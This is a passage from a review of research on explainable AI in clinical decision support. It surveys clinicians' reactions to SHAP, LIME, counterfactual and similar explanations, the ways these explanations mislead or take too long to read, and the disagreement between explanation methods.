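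An older interview study, *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019), describes another use for explanations. Ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto each imagined disagreeing with a model. In the intensive care version, an alarm warned of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who had not seemed at risk. In the emergency version, a triage score put a child who looked well in a high-risk category. The clinicians saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions, for instance to patients and colleagues, which is different from finding out whether they or the model were right. Someone who may have to defend a decision could want the model's reasons on record even if those reasons would never have changed it.

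The Toronto clinicians would accept poor accuracy if it was clear why the model fell short, and they wanted to see how certain it was of each prediction. They would keep using a tool only if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients. As a group, they knew more about machine learning than most clinicians do, because the researchers had picked people already familiar with such tools.

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They also found that the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output within their existing work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures.

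Clinicians differ in how much they want to know about the model itself. In two of Van Dort's studies they cared about the output and had no interest in how the model worked, while in two others some participants also wanted a global explanation. Explanations can also be too detailed. Gambetti and colleagues describe a tool from 2020 that predicts failures of blood clotting in the first ten minutes of hospital care and explains itself at three levels of complexity. Clinicians found the third level too complex, and they trusted the prediction equally with or without an explanation.

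### Complaints older than the explanations

Much of this would have been familiar to anyone who worked with medication alerts, which warn prescribers about unsafe doses or drug combinations. In *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* (2018), Marcilly, Ammenwerth and colleagues condensed the design advice in nine publications into 58 principles and added two of their own. They then matched the principles with faults that earlier studies had found in real systems.

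Clinicians received too many alerts, some of them absurd, such as pregnancy warnings for male patients. Some alerts came too late in the ordering process to be useful, and some took up to 15 seconds to appear. Others contained too much text; the recommended length for describing the problem is under ten words. Some conflicted with the record of what the patient was taking. Nurses who did not prescribe received alerts about prescribing.

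Even the demand for explanations is old. Users of medication alerts complained that they could not tell why an alert had appeared or which data the system had checked, and one of the six main design principles is to make the system transparent. Marcilly and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is lopsided because publications in this field tend to report faults. Matching these faults to the principles shows that problems follow when designers ignore a principle, but not that following it helps. Fifteen of the principles had no matching fault.

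Explanations of machine-learning models add further problems. A drug alert can be explained by naming two drugs that interact, but a model with dozens of features cannot be explained that briefly, so the clinician gets a chart that takes time and often training to read. In several of Van Dort's studies, staff struggled with the chart itself. An explanation can also lead doctors to object to a feature behind a risk score they accept, or to treat the features' contributions as a list of things to fix.

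It is less clear whether explanations add to over-reliance. Van Dort and colleagues connect the staff's fears with earlier findings that explanations can create unwarranted trust. But staff mostly described fears of colleagues following a recommendation, which they could do without seeing an explanation. All the systems discussed in the interviews came with explanations, so the interviews cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recommendations.

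### How the complaints compare with the earlier list

The table compares the hospital findings with the seven problems that Zytek and colleagues listed in 2021. The last five rows show problems that are not on their list. Some matches are loose because the hospital studies used different categories.

| Problem | Colorado screeners | Hospital staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of trust | Tended to ignore scores that contradicted their intuition | Trust depends on accuracy, data quality and fit with clinical knowledge |
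| Disagreements | Had no settled way of handling them | Check the model's reasons or return to their own judgement |
| Unclear consequences | Not a problem, according to the researchers | Want advice on what to do next |
| Accountability | Not a problem, according to the researchers | Want to justify decisions to patients and colleagues |
| Ethical concerns | Feared that people would look only at the number | Fear overtreatment and poor predictions for unusual patients |
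| Confusing prediction target | One team did not understand the score | Doctors testing a COVID-19 prototype could not tell how its X-ray score affected the predicted risk |
| Unhelpful prediction target | Not a problem, according to the researchers | No direct complaint, though many want to know what they can change |
| Time pressure | Had minutes for each case | Cannot spend long interpreting a display |
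| Data quality | Two found the information confusing, perhaps because of the study's artificial data | Scores rest on missing or outdated records |
| Workflow fit | Thought some pages suited only training or supervision | Want the model in the health record, at the right moment |
| False alarms and extra work | Not reported | More patients to review; staff rejected one alarm altogether |
| Training | Not reported | Patchy, even for tools already in use |

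The biggest difference is over accountability, which Zytek and colleagues had ruled out as a problem. The Toronto clinicians wanted explanations partly so they could answer for their decisions. The Dutch clinicians in Mingels and Penders's study reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty when using such a system. A local explanation might help a doctor defend a decision, but it cannot determine who is responsible when the model is wrong.

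False alarms and extra work are probably missing from the Colorado results because the screeners had only seen simulations when the study took place, and people notice these problems after weeks of use. Problems with training may be missing for the same reason.

Time pressure is the most serious gap in the list because it also affects the remedies. Nearly every remedy that Zytek and colleagues proposed, apart from retraining the model, gives the user more to look at. A hospital that added them all to the screen could easily make the model harder to use.

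Bias is on the 2021 list but is not among Van Dort's themes. Clinicians may care about bias but not report it, because they can't tell from one patient's chart that a model does worse for a whole group of patients.

### How much weight the opinions can bear

Most studies of explainable clinical models don't report asking clinicians about them. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 studies published between 2018 and 2025. Only 18 reported any physician feedback, usability testing or pilot deployment. The others relied mainly on old data and offline tests. Yet about 54 of the 62 studies (87%) reported that the model had become easier to interpret, including at least 36 that reported none of those checks.

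Abbas and colleagues also report that clinicians' trust scores were 12 to 18 percentage points higher in studies where the model was accurate and the explanation matched it closely than in studies that had not measured the explanation's quality. This is weak evidence. They call their review a meta-analysis but pooled no effects, because the studies measured different things. They are also inconsistent about how many studies had trust or agreement scores, giving nine in one place and 22.5%, which would be 14 studies, in another. Higher trust also does not show that clinicians made better judgements.

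When researchers do ask clinicians, they ask only a few. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. The qualitative studies had between 2 and 21 participants, and about half of the quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Small samples are normal for interviews, which can uncover a problem without measuring how common it is. They are a bigger weakness in quantitative studies, whose purpose is measurement. Researchers acknowledged sample size as a limitation in only six of the 21 quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants.

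Twelve of the sixteen studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed tested a prototype or a system that the hospital had not yet introduced. Participants had to guess how they would use it, and they may have been polite in their answers. The reviewers rated most of the studies as high in quality, but found that almost all of them failed to properly describe the relationship between researchers and participants. That relationship matters if, for example, a doctor is interviewed by the colleague who built the tool.

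Gambetti and colleagues likewise conclude that clinicians mostly view explained systems positively, and that their main complaints are mental effort and clashes with clinical knowledge. Their survey isn't fully independent support, since two of its 16 papers are also in Van Dort's review, and one concerns a stress-tracking app for college students. They also found that only two of the 16 development teams had asked clinicians for their views before building anything. A team that waits until the prototype is finished can still fix confusing colours, but it will find it much harder to change what the model predicts if clinicians wanted something different.

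### What happens when hospitals use the tools

Four of Van Dort's studies looked at tools already in routine use, which predicted malnutrition, sepsis, delirium and deterioration on the ward. All four tools showed which features mattered. The researchers spoke to 69 staff in total.

Clinicians' experiences in these studies differed from some of the expectations formed with prototypes. In three studies of systems not yet in use, staff thought explanations would help them talk to patients about risk. The dietitians, whose system was live, did not mention the score to patients, and their conversations did not change. Physicians who tried the COVID-19 prototype expected it to help them plan staffing and beds. The dietitians found that their tool added work by identifying more patients to review, though they also thought it caught some patients they would otherwise have seen only days later.

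In three of the four studies, some users did not understand how the model worked or what its features meant, even with an explanation on the screen. It isn't clear how much this mattered. Physicians using the sepsis system generally responded to its alerts and made them part of their diagnostic routine, whether or not they understood the machine learning behind it. People in the Colorado child welfare trial also used the prediction without fully understanding the reasons for it. The interviews do not show whether the physicians were right to respond to the alerts.

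Cardiologists tested the Danish heart-rhythm tool when it was close to deployment. Gambetti and colleagues report that many of them did not change their decisions, though they said such a tool could make them more confident. Added confidence is welcome when the decision is right, but it makes a wrong decision harder to correct.

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* the same year, that measured use directly instead of relying on what doctors remembered and chose to report in interviews. The tool, SHAKED, runs on several large language models, the technology behind chatbots. For four weeks, doctors in one unit of a busy emergency department had access to it while a parallel unit worked as usual. The trial covered 1,138 patients.

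Use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Separately, each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). If that effect is constant, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift has about a 20% chance four hours later. Bad advice is unlikely to explain the decline, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so doctors had no obvious gain in speed to encourage them to keep using the tool.

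Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue. Fatigue could plausibly explain the decline within a shift, but so could later hours that were busier or brought fewer cases suited to the tool. Fatigue within a shift also doesn't explain why use fell over the four weeks, which looks more like novelty wearing off. The doctors also used the tool selectively, with about three times the odds of using it for radiology consultations.

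Yesil does not say whether SHAKED explained its suggestions, so the trial is evidence about time and workload, not about explanations. Still, a doctor who has stopped opening the tool will not read its explanations, and designers who test explanations on rested volunteers will not see this happen.

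## Why are explanations hard to read during clinical work?

A clinician who opens an explanation may still misread it or get nothing from it. Researchers usually discover these problems by asking clinicians to think aloud as they read a prototype. A better label would fix some of the faults they have found, but others come from the limits of the model itself.

### Unfamiliar units and baselines

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Eight of the 15 had never used AI at work. All of them looked at the case of the same real patient, whose risk of decompensation (a sudden worsening of heart failure) a model had predicted from seven blood values. The researchers explained this prediction with a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactual explanations, and an "anchor", a rule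 giving conditions under which the model makes the prediction. The rule used only two of the seven values.

Participants received a short introduction to each format, but seven of them were still unsure at some point what the SHAP values meant. Several did not understand the axis labels and units until an interviewer explained them. The explanation was quick, so a plain legend might be enough, but a doctor on a night shift would have to understand the chart without an interviewer's help.

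SHAP's baseline is hard to explain because doctors read a blood test against its normal range, whereas SHAP's bars start from the model's average prediction. One nurse said the chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. The data in this study contained 95 records with decompensation and 78 without, so the average prediction would be around 55%. The bars for a patient with a 40% risk would then add up to a reduction, even though a cardiologist would find that risk alarming.

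The counterfactual table caused a different mistake. Each of its three rows described a separate what-if scenario, but six participants read the rows as measurements of the patient over time. Someone who makes this mistake could think a patient is recovering when nothing has changed.

Colours can mislead too. In *Usability Testing of an Explainable AI-enhanced Tool for Clinical Decision Support*, Kibria, Kucirka and Mostafa (2025) tested a tool that predicts depression after childbirth. Without any training, eleven doctors, six nurses and three midwives in the United States entered made-up patients and thought aloud about the results. They liked the SHAP chart for the individual patient but struggled with a global one. A gauge showed the risk in green up to 50%, orange up to 70% and red above that. One participant worried that a junior colleague would take the middle colour to mean all was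 well, and wanted to know the scientific basis for the cut-offs. The worry is justified, since a woman with a 45% chance of depression would be in the green zone.

### Equal bars, unequal changes in risk

A SHAP chart can mislead even a reader who knows what the bars are. Many models add up terms on the log-odds scale, then convert the total to a percentage. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For some of the most widely used models, SHAP software by default calculates the contributions before the conversion, so the bars are in log-odds.

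Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. For a contribution of +0.7,

$$\text{new odds}=e^{0.7}\times\frac{p}{1-p}\approx 2\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the risk before the model takes this feature into account. A risk of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Doubling them gives 2 to 19, or about 10%. A risk of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or about 67%.

| Risk before | Risk after a contribution of +0.7 | Change in percentage points |
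|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 13 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

All four patients would have a bar of the same length. If the hospital reviews everyone whose risk is above 60%, the feature behind the bar triggers a review for the patient who starts at 50% but not for the one who starts at 5%. A doctor who sees only the bar can't tell these two cases apart, because the feature's effect in percentage points depends on the patient's risk based on the other features.

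Software can also calculate contributions in percentage points, though this often takes more computing. In the invented example of the woman with raised lactate, the bars were 12 points for lactate and 8 for age. In log-odds, the bars become 0.82 and 0.53, and few doctors would recognise those numbers as a rise in risk from 10% to 30%. Neither Haas and colleagues nor Kibria and colleagues report whether their participants could turn a bar's length into a change in risk, so it is unknown how often clinicians make this error.

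### Too much detail for the time available

Seven of the heart professionals complained that the counterfactual table held too many numbers or took too long to read. One said physicians see many patients and have to decide quickly, and the table didn't help with that. The anchor was much quicker to read. Six participants praised the overview it gave, but ten found it too simple, because any cardiologist already knew that the two blood values mattered. Shortening an explanation can therefore remove the information the reader didn't already know.

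Developers can misjudge how long clinicians need to read an explanation. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator brought together clinicians, regulators and data scientists. The group looked at LIME charts for a neural network that predicted heart attacks. The data scientists thought the charts were simple, but the clinicians said they would need a lot of time to work out how the features combined to put a patient at high or low risk. Their criticism is fair, because the charts give each feature a separate bar and don't show how features interact.

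The same group of clinicians saw two versions of a counterfactual chart. The original showed the decision paths of every tree in a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and they found it overwhelming. The simplified version had one bar for each feature, showing how far changing that feature would shift the prediction. They found this easier, but still thought it would take considerable time to use.

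Reading times are available for only two clinicians, who took part in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of explanation formats. They thought aloud while judging whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed, and spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on a decision tree. At that pace, a doctor with 20 patients would need about six minutes to read the SHAP charts and more than ten to read the decision trees. Thinking aloud slows people down, so the real times may be shorter, but the difference would still matter on a busy ward.

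Data entry also takes time. In Kibria's study, clinicians needed a median of 50 seconds to enter their first patient and about 25 for each of the next two. One clinician pointed out that a visit lasts 15 or 20 minutes and wanted the tool to take the data from the health record.

### Comparison patients who don't look comparable

Explaining predictions with similar past patients went badly in a test reported in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (Anjara, Janik and colleagues, 2023). Ten oncologists at a hospital in Madrid looked at a prototype that predicted whether lung cancer would return after treatment. They first saw only a score, a 61% risk of relapse. The researchers then added the explanation, which showed a few past patients who had influenced the prediction beside the current patient's details. For a second, more complex case, the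 oncologists saw everything on the screen at once.

Seven of the ten said the example patients confused them, and only three understood the idea behind the examples. One oncologist asked whether the system had compared the patient with just the two people on the screen or with a larger group. The developers had used a group of 1,348 patients, and the screen mentioned a sample of over 1,000, but the examples were more noticeable and made the model look much less well supported than it was.

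Others doubted that the examples were relevant. In the complex case, one oncologist objected that the two patients had received different treatment and surgery, so their predictions should differ too. A method can rate two patients as similar because they share many recorded details, even if they differ in the one a specialist would look at first. The display also did not rank the details by importance. For example, it listed heart disease without showing whether this meant a serious condition or a well-controlled irregular heartbeat.

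Four of the ten oncologists found the system useful as it was. The other six couldn't see it fitting into their working day, although four of them would use it if it changed. The test was small, all the oncologists worked in one department, and most were thinking aloud in a second language. But it revealed a problem that months of earlier meetings with clinicians had not, and the developers had considered the examples a sufficient explanation. In the later German interviews, the people who misread the counterfactual table had also misunderstood the purpose of the extra rows of patient data, which suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to this prototype.

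### Reasons that suggest no action

Kibria and colleagues illustrate their tool with an invented pregnant patient whose risk of depression is 74.6%. The three factors that contribute most to this risk are her history of depression, her age and her coverage by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Her midwife can't change any of these. Participants asked what they should do once they knew a patient was at high risk, and several wanted a panel of recommendations.

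Oncologists in Madrid wanted to know how each possible treatment would change a patient's risk of relapse. They already had a tool that did this for breast cancer. A better chart can't show this if the model has only learned which patients tend to relapse.

Counterfactual explanations seem to fill the gap, which makes them riskier than a chart that obviously offers no advice. Six of the German participants thought the table could help them choose a treatment. Others found its suggestions useless or dangerous:

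- The table lowered the patient's level of NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain. Doctors can't change it directly, as the internist pointed out.
- It raised haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. One cardiologist feared that this would prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong step.
- It included a sodium level of 155, which the same cardiologist called "incompatible with life". That is an exaggeration, but no doctor would aim for it.

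In the British workshops, one chart implied that a patient could move to low risk by becoming younger. Developers can exclude impossible changes like this one, but it is much harder to exclude possible changes that wouldn't help, because that requires knowing what causes the outcome.

### What clinicians asked for when they had only a score

The studies so far asked clinicians to react to explanations that researchers had chosen, but a Norwegian team started without any. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed this team for 18 months as it developed a tool that predicts cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. The developers first asked clinicians what kind of explanation they would need but got no useful answers, so they showed three specialists only a risk score for real infants and waited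 for questions. To protect the infants, the specialists saw each score only after deciding on further care.

The score for the first infant was 1%, which matched the specialists' view, and they had no questions. They were slightly worried about the second infant, but the score was again 1%. One specialist asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video, to find out if they were "thinking alike", but she did not ask how the model worked.

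The developers then watched the specialists settle a disagreement. One had noticed signs of cerebral palsy in an infant, and the other two had not. She replayed a ten-second clip three times, pointing at the screen, until they saw them too. To direct attention to specific moments in a similar way, the developers built a graph of the model's predicted risk for each five-second segment of the video. When the third infant's score was 8%, the specialists went straight to the last 30 seconds, where the graph rose. They found a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when it appears alone.

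Unlike a feature contribution, the graph only shows specialists where to look. It doesn't give the model's reasons, and the specialists judge the evidence themselves, using skills they already have. The developers had expected to need SHAP or heatmaps and were surprised that nobody asked for them.

The model put the eighth infant's risk at 76%, but the specialists considered it low. One specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do very well. The specialists still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the infant more closely. Sporsem and colleagues don't report whether the infant developed the condition, so the model's warning may have been useful or may have caused unnecessary worry. Specialists can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only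 between the ages of one and two.

Using the graph involves replaying videos, which takes time, so a hospital that buys such a tool to save work may be disappointed. Sporsem and colleagues also warn of an illusion of understanding. A specialist who finds a clenched fist in a high-risk segment may assume that the fist caused the high rating, when something else could have caused it. She may then trust the model as she would a colleague. The study covered nine infants and three specialists, and two of its authors were also informants.

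### Fidelity or readability?

An explanation has high fidelity if it closely matches what the model does. Bergomi and colleagues measured this by checking whether each explanation led to the same answer as the model. SHAP did so in all 50 cases and the decision trees in 48. In the other two, a doctor following the tree would have reached "home" when the model's answer was "hospital", or the reverse. SHAP's contributions add up to the model's output by design, which makes its perfect result less impressive. Matching the answer is also a weak test of fidelity, since different reasons can lead to the same answer.

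The case for readability is that an explanation nobody has time to read is useless, however accurate. Anjara and colleagues defend simple, intuitive explanations of single predictions, even if they omit some of the model's mathematical detail. The simplified chart in the British workshops and the merged features in the Colorado screening tool also sacrificed detail for readability.

The case for fidelity is strongest when the clinician and the model disagree, because the designers may have left out the detail that is wrong. The two-value rule in the German anchor covered every risk from 67% to 100%. A faulty potassium result could therefore push a patient from 70% to 95% without changing the rule, and the cardiologist would never learn that potassium had played a part. Anjara and colleagues also quote other researchers' objection that current explanations are unreliable for individual decisions.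 If that is right, making them easier to read only increases people's confidence in unreliable explanations.

One way to avoid the trade-off is to use a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. Haas and colleagues recommend this where it is feasible, and the British regulators favoured it if the simpler model performed about as well. In the workshops, logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, predicted heart attacks at least as well as the neural network but clearly worse than the random forest. Of the patients it classed as high risk, 46% really were, compared with 83% for the random forest. The patients were synthetic, so these figures may not carry over to a real clinic.

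A model that needs no separate explanation can still be hard to read. One of the three formats in the Italian comparison was a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the features depend on one another. The diagram is the model itself, so it involves no approximation. Clinicians rated it the least understandable of the three formats, and the two who thought aloud often skipped it. Bergomi and colleagues acknowledge that the training the clinicians received may have been inadequate.

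The Norwegian graph comes closest to offering both. Its values are the model's own outputs for short video clips, which specialists know how to judge. Seven blood values are harder to split into parts that specialists can judge. For tabular data, eight of the German participants wanted several formats together, and one suggested showing SHAP first, with the counterfactuals a click away. This compromise is reasonable if the first screen never hides a feature large enough to explain an error. But busy users may not click, and the Colorado screeners seldom found anything beyond the default page helpful.

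### Preferred formats and better decisions

Twelve of the 15 German clinicians ranked the SHAP chart first, while two chose the anchor and one the counterfactual table. They liked the chart's bars and colours, and ten said it agreed with their own clinical judgement. As with the Colorado screeners, they may therefore have liked the chart partly because it confirmed what they already thought, and not only because of its format.

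Preferences also depend on the reader's job. In the Italian comparison, five infectious disease specialists and five emergency medicine specialists each assessed ten real patients, using SHAP, a decision tree and the Bayesian network for each patient. The infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their assessments. The emergency doctors preferred it in 44% and the tree in 36%, and one said the trees resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use. Clinicians who saw the same patients seldom agreed on how understandable an explanation was. Mingels and Penders likewise concluded from their Dutch interviews that what clinicians need to know varies with their role and setting.

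None of these studies shows that the preferred format leads to better decisions, and most could not have shown this. The German participants discussed a single patient, the oncologists in Madrid commented on a display, and the American test used fictional pregnant patients. Only the Italian comparison had many cases with a known answer, which was whether the hospital had admitted the patient.

Bergomi and colleagues chose each clinician's ten patients so that the model was right about five and wrong about five. The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong, yet they agreed with 86% of all the predictions. They must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%), even if they accepted every correct one.

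The explanations may not be the cause. The wrong predictions tended to concern borderline patients, for whom either answer could be defended, and they came after five correct ones, which may have increased trust. No clinician recorded a judgement before seeing the prediction, and no group worked without explanations. The clinicians rated SHAP the easiest format to understand, but every clinician saw all three formats before answering, so the results can't show whether SHAP made the wrong predictions easier or harder to catch.

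## What happens when explanations contradict each other or clinical knowledge?

Two explanation methods, such as SHAP and LIME, can give different reasons for the same prediction. Clinicians won't see the conflict if their tool shows only one method's output. The developer's choice of method may therefore determine which reasons every clinician on a ward sees.

### Why two methods give different reasons

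*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that no method can measure a feature's contribution without making assumptions. One assumption is the baseline, the average score a patient is compared with. The invented woman with raised lactate scored 30%, compared with an average of 10% for all patients, and SHAP attributed 12 points of the difference to lactate and 8 to age. If a hospital instead compared her with patients her own age, whose average is 14%, lactate would account for all 16 points of the difference and age for none. Both explanations are correct, because each explains how her score differs from that of a different group.

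LIME's result depends on which altered copies of a patient's data it uses. Suppose a model's risk rises steeply as lactate goes from 2 to 4 and stays flat above that. For a patient with a lactate of 7, copies with values between 6 and 8 would all get the same score, so LIME would give lactate no weight. If the copies had values from 1 to 8, LIME would give lactate a large weight. Alalawi (2026) points out in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* that LIME also creates its copies at random, so two runs can rank the same patient's features differently.

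Methods also treat correlated features differently. Another model might use only lactate, predicting 30% if it is raised and 5% if it is normal. One patient in five has a raised lactate, so the average prediction is 10%. The record also contains bicarbonate, which is low in exactly the same patients, but the model ignores it. For a patient with raised lactate, one version of SHAP fills in unknown features from randomly chosen patients, and gives lactate 20 points and bicarbonate 0. Another version uses the average prediction for patients who share the known features. For patients with low bicarbonate that average is 30%, because they all have raised lactate, so each feature gets 10 points. A doctor looking at the second chart could easily think the model had used the bicarbonate result. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions are guaranteed to match only if the features are independent.

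*GRANITE* (2026) identifies interactions between features as another cause of disagreement. SHAP divides an interaction among the features involved, whereas PredDiff counts it in full for each of them. For the woman with raised lactate, PredDiff would give 16 points to lactate and 12 to age, a total of 28 when there are only 20 to explain. GRANITE splits the cases into groups within which interactions or correlations matter less, so that the methods give more similar answers.

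### Measuring agreement between two lists

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) reported the first systematic measurement of disagreement between explanations. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at three American companies, 21 of whom said they had often encountered conflicting explanations. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the sizes of feature contributions across methods, because the units differ. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, the order of those features and the sign of their contributions.

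If *A* and *B* are the sets of the *k* largest contributions from two methods, then

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only shared features that push the prediction in the same direction. Both also divide the count by *k*. In this invented example, a plus sign means the feature raised the risk.

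| Position | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lactate (+) | Lactate (+) |
| 2 | Age (+) | Respiratory rate (+) |
| 3 | Respiratory rate (+) | Heart rate (+) |
| 4 | Creatinine (+) | Temperature (−) |
| 5 | Blood pressure (+) | Blood pressure (−) |

The lists share lactate, respiratory rate and blood pressure, so feature agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Lactate and blood pressure rank the same in both, so rank agreement is 0.4. Lactate and respiratory rate have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is also 0.4. Although these two scores are equal, the sign disagreement would matter much more to a doctor, who would care a great deal whether the patient's blood pressure raised or lowered the risk but hardly at all whether respiratory rate came second or third.

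The threshold for a good score depends on how many features the model has. With 50 features, two random top-five lists would share an average of half a feature, so sharing three is a lot. With seven features, any two top-five lists must share at least three, so 0.6 is the lowest possible score.

### What Krishna and colleagues found

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on six kinds of predictive model. They used four non-clinical datasets, which contained criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs.

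For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. For news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. The results for photographs depended on the size of the features. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked large patches of the image very similarly (correlation 0.90), but two other methods, which ranked single pixels, had almost no correlation (0.001). Conflicts tended to increase with the number of features, so hospital models with hundreds of features may be especially prone to them.

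In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Neither kind of reason shows which explanation describes the model more accurately.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about everyday work described an arbitrary rule, or no way at all, for choosing between conflicting explanations. Only 14 people, those who had met the problem in practice, gave these responses. Seven had a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no answer. The other two suggested measuring how closely each explanation matched the model. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but these people were users of explanation methods,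 and a ward doctor is unlikely to have a better rule.

### Later results with medical data

Later medical studies have had mixed results. Alalawi trained five models to recognise stages of liver disease from the age, sex and blood tests of 615 people. Across 20 combinations of model and stage, SHAP's and LIME's lists of the five most important features had one to four features in common. The models used 12 features, so two random lists of five would share about two on average. Only 21 people had fibrosis, one of the stages, so the results for that stage are especially uncertain.

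*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026) compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, and found a correlation of at most 0.11 between any two rankings. Some of these differences are expected, because permutation importance is a global measure of how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature. In contrast, *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME had the same top three features: how well the heart pumps, diabetes and age.

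The heart failure study treats this match as strong evidence that the three features are the core predictors. The review *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2026) found that many studies combine methods this way to cross-check their findings. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two methods that accurately describe a flawed model will also agree, and Alalawi cites evidence that correlated features distort both SHAP and LIME.

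Explanations can also differ between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets between models whose predictions matched. Models of different types often had different explanations. Clinicians could therefore see new reasons for the same scores if their hospital replaces its model with an equally accurate one.

### Explanations compared with expert knowledge

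In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared explanations with what experts thought important. They used electronic records from two hospitals in Queensland, Australia. One set of models predicted whether a child would be readmitted within 30 days, and the other whether an adult's condition would trigger a red-flag alert within eight hours. Each set had a logistic regression, a model made of many decision trees, and a neural network. The explanations came from the regression's own weights, SHAP, and Deep Taylor Decomposition, a technique for neural networks.

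The top-five lists for adult deterioration were:

| Position | SHAP | Regression weights | Deep Taylor Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | Number of systolic readings | Number of measured events |
| 4 | Number of recorded vital signs | Number of respiratory rate readings | Number of recorded vital signs |
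| 5 | Lowest oxygen saturation | Diastolic blood pressure | Oxygen saturation |

The second and third lists share only oxygen saturation, and its position differs between them, so their feature agreement is 0.2 and their rank agreement is 0. Brankovic and colleagues judged the overall match with clinical knowledge to be reasonable but inconsistent. For readmission, all three methods ranked the number of previous hospital stays first. But the top five predictors for the regression, the type of model doctors trust most, included only one that the administrators had suggested.

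They saw three clinical causes for such mismatches: the records lack information that matters, they contain errors and contradictions, and many bodily signals depend on each other, so different models use different ones. On the technical side, training minimises only prediction error, so a model may miss a relationship that matters clinically. SHAP can also give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated.

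The study can't show how much each cause contributed, because both the models and the explanation methods differed. The lists are also global explanations, which add up the results for all patients, so a doctor might see something quite different for one patient.

*Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, a 2024 follow-up by Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, compared explanations with the recorded triggers of real deterioration alerts. The match was moderate, between 0.47 and 0.8, and they concluded that the explanations were not trustworthy enough to guide treatment. This is a useful test, but a mismatch doesn't prove an explanation is wrong. A model might predict a blood pressure alert from a heart rate that began rising hours earlier. An accurate explanation would then name heart rate, not the blood pressure that later triggered the alert.

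### How intensive care staff reacted

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians about conflicting explanations. In 2024 they interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care units across Australia. Half had more than 20 years' experience. Eleven had used decision-support tools, but none of those tools used AI.

The participants worked through two scenarios with a prototype that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each patient, they saw the vital signs, some medical background and the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. In the first scenario, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alert, while the other method did not include it. In the second, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The predictions were correct in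 both scenarios.

Twelve of the 14 participants said the explanation would prompt them to review the patient, and they would combine that review with everything else they knew rather than settle the explanation first. Three said that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision, which a senior doctor compared to different pieces of evidence supporting one conclusion. Three participants, possibly including some of the same people, warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them, and the same senior doctor said that information out of context could reduce the doctor's own certainty.

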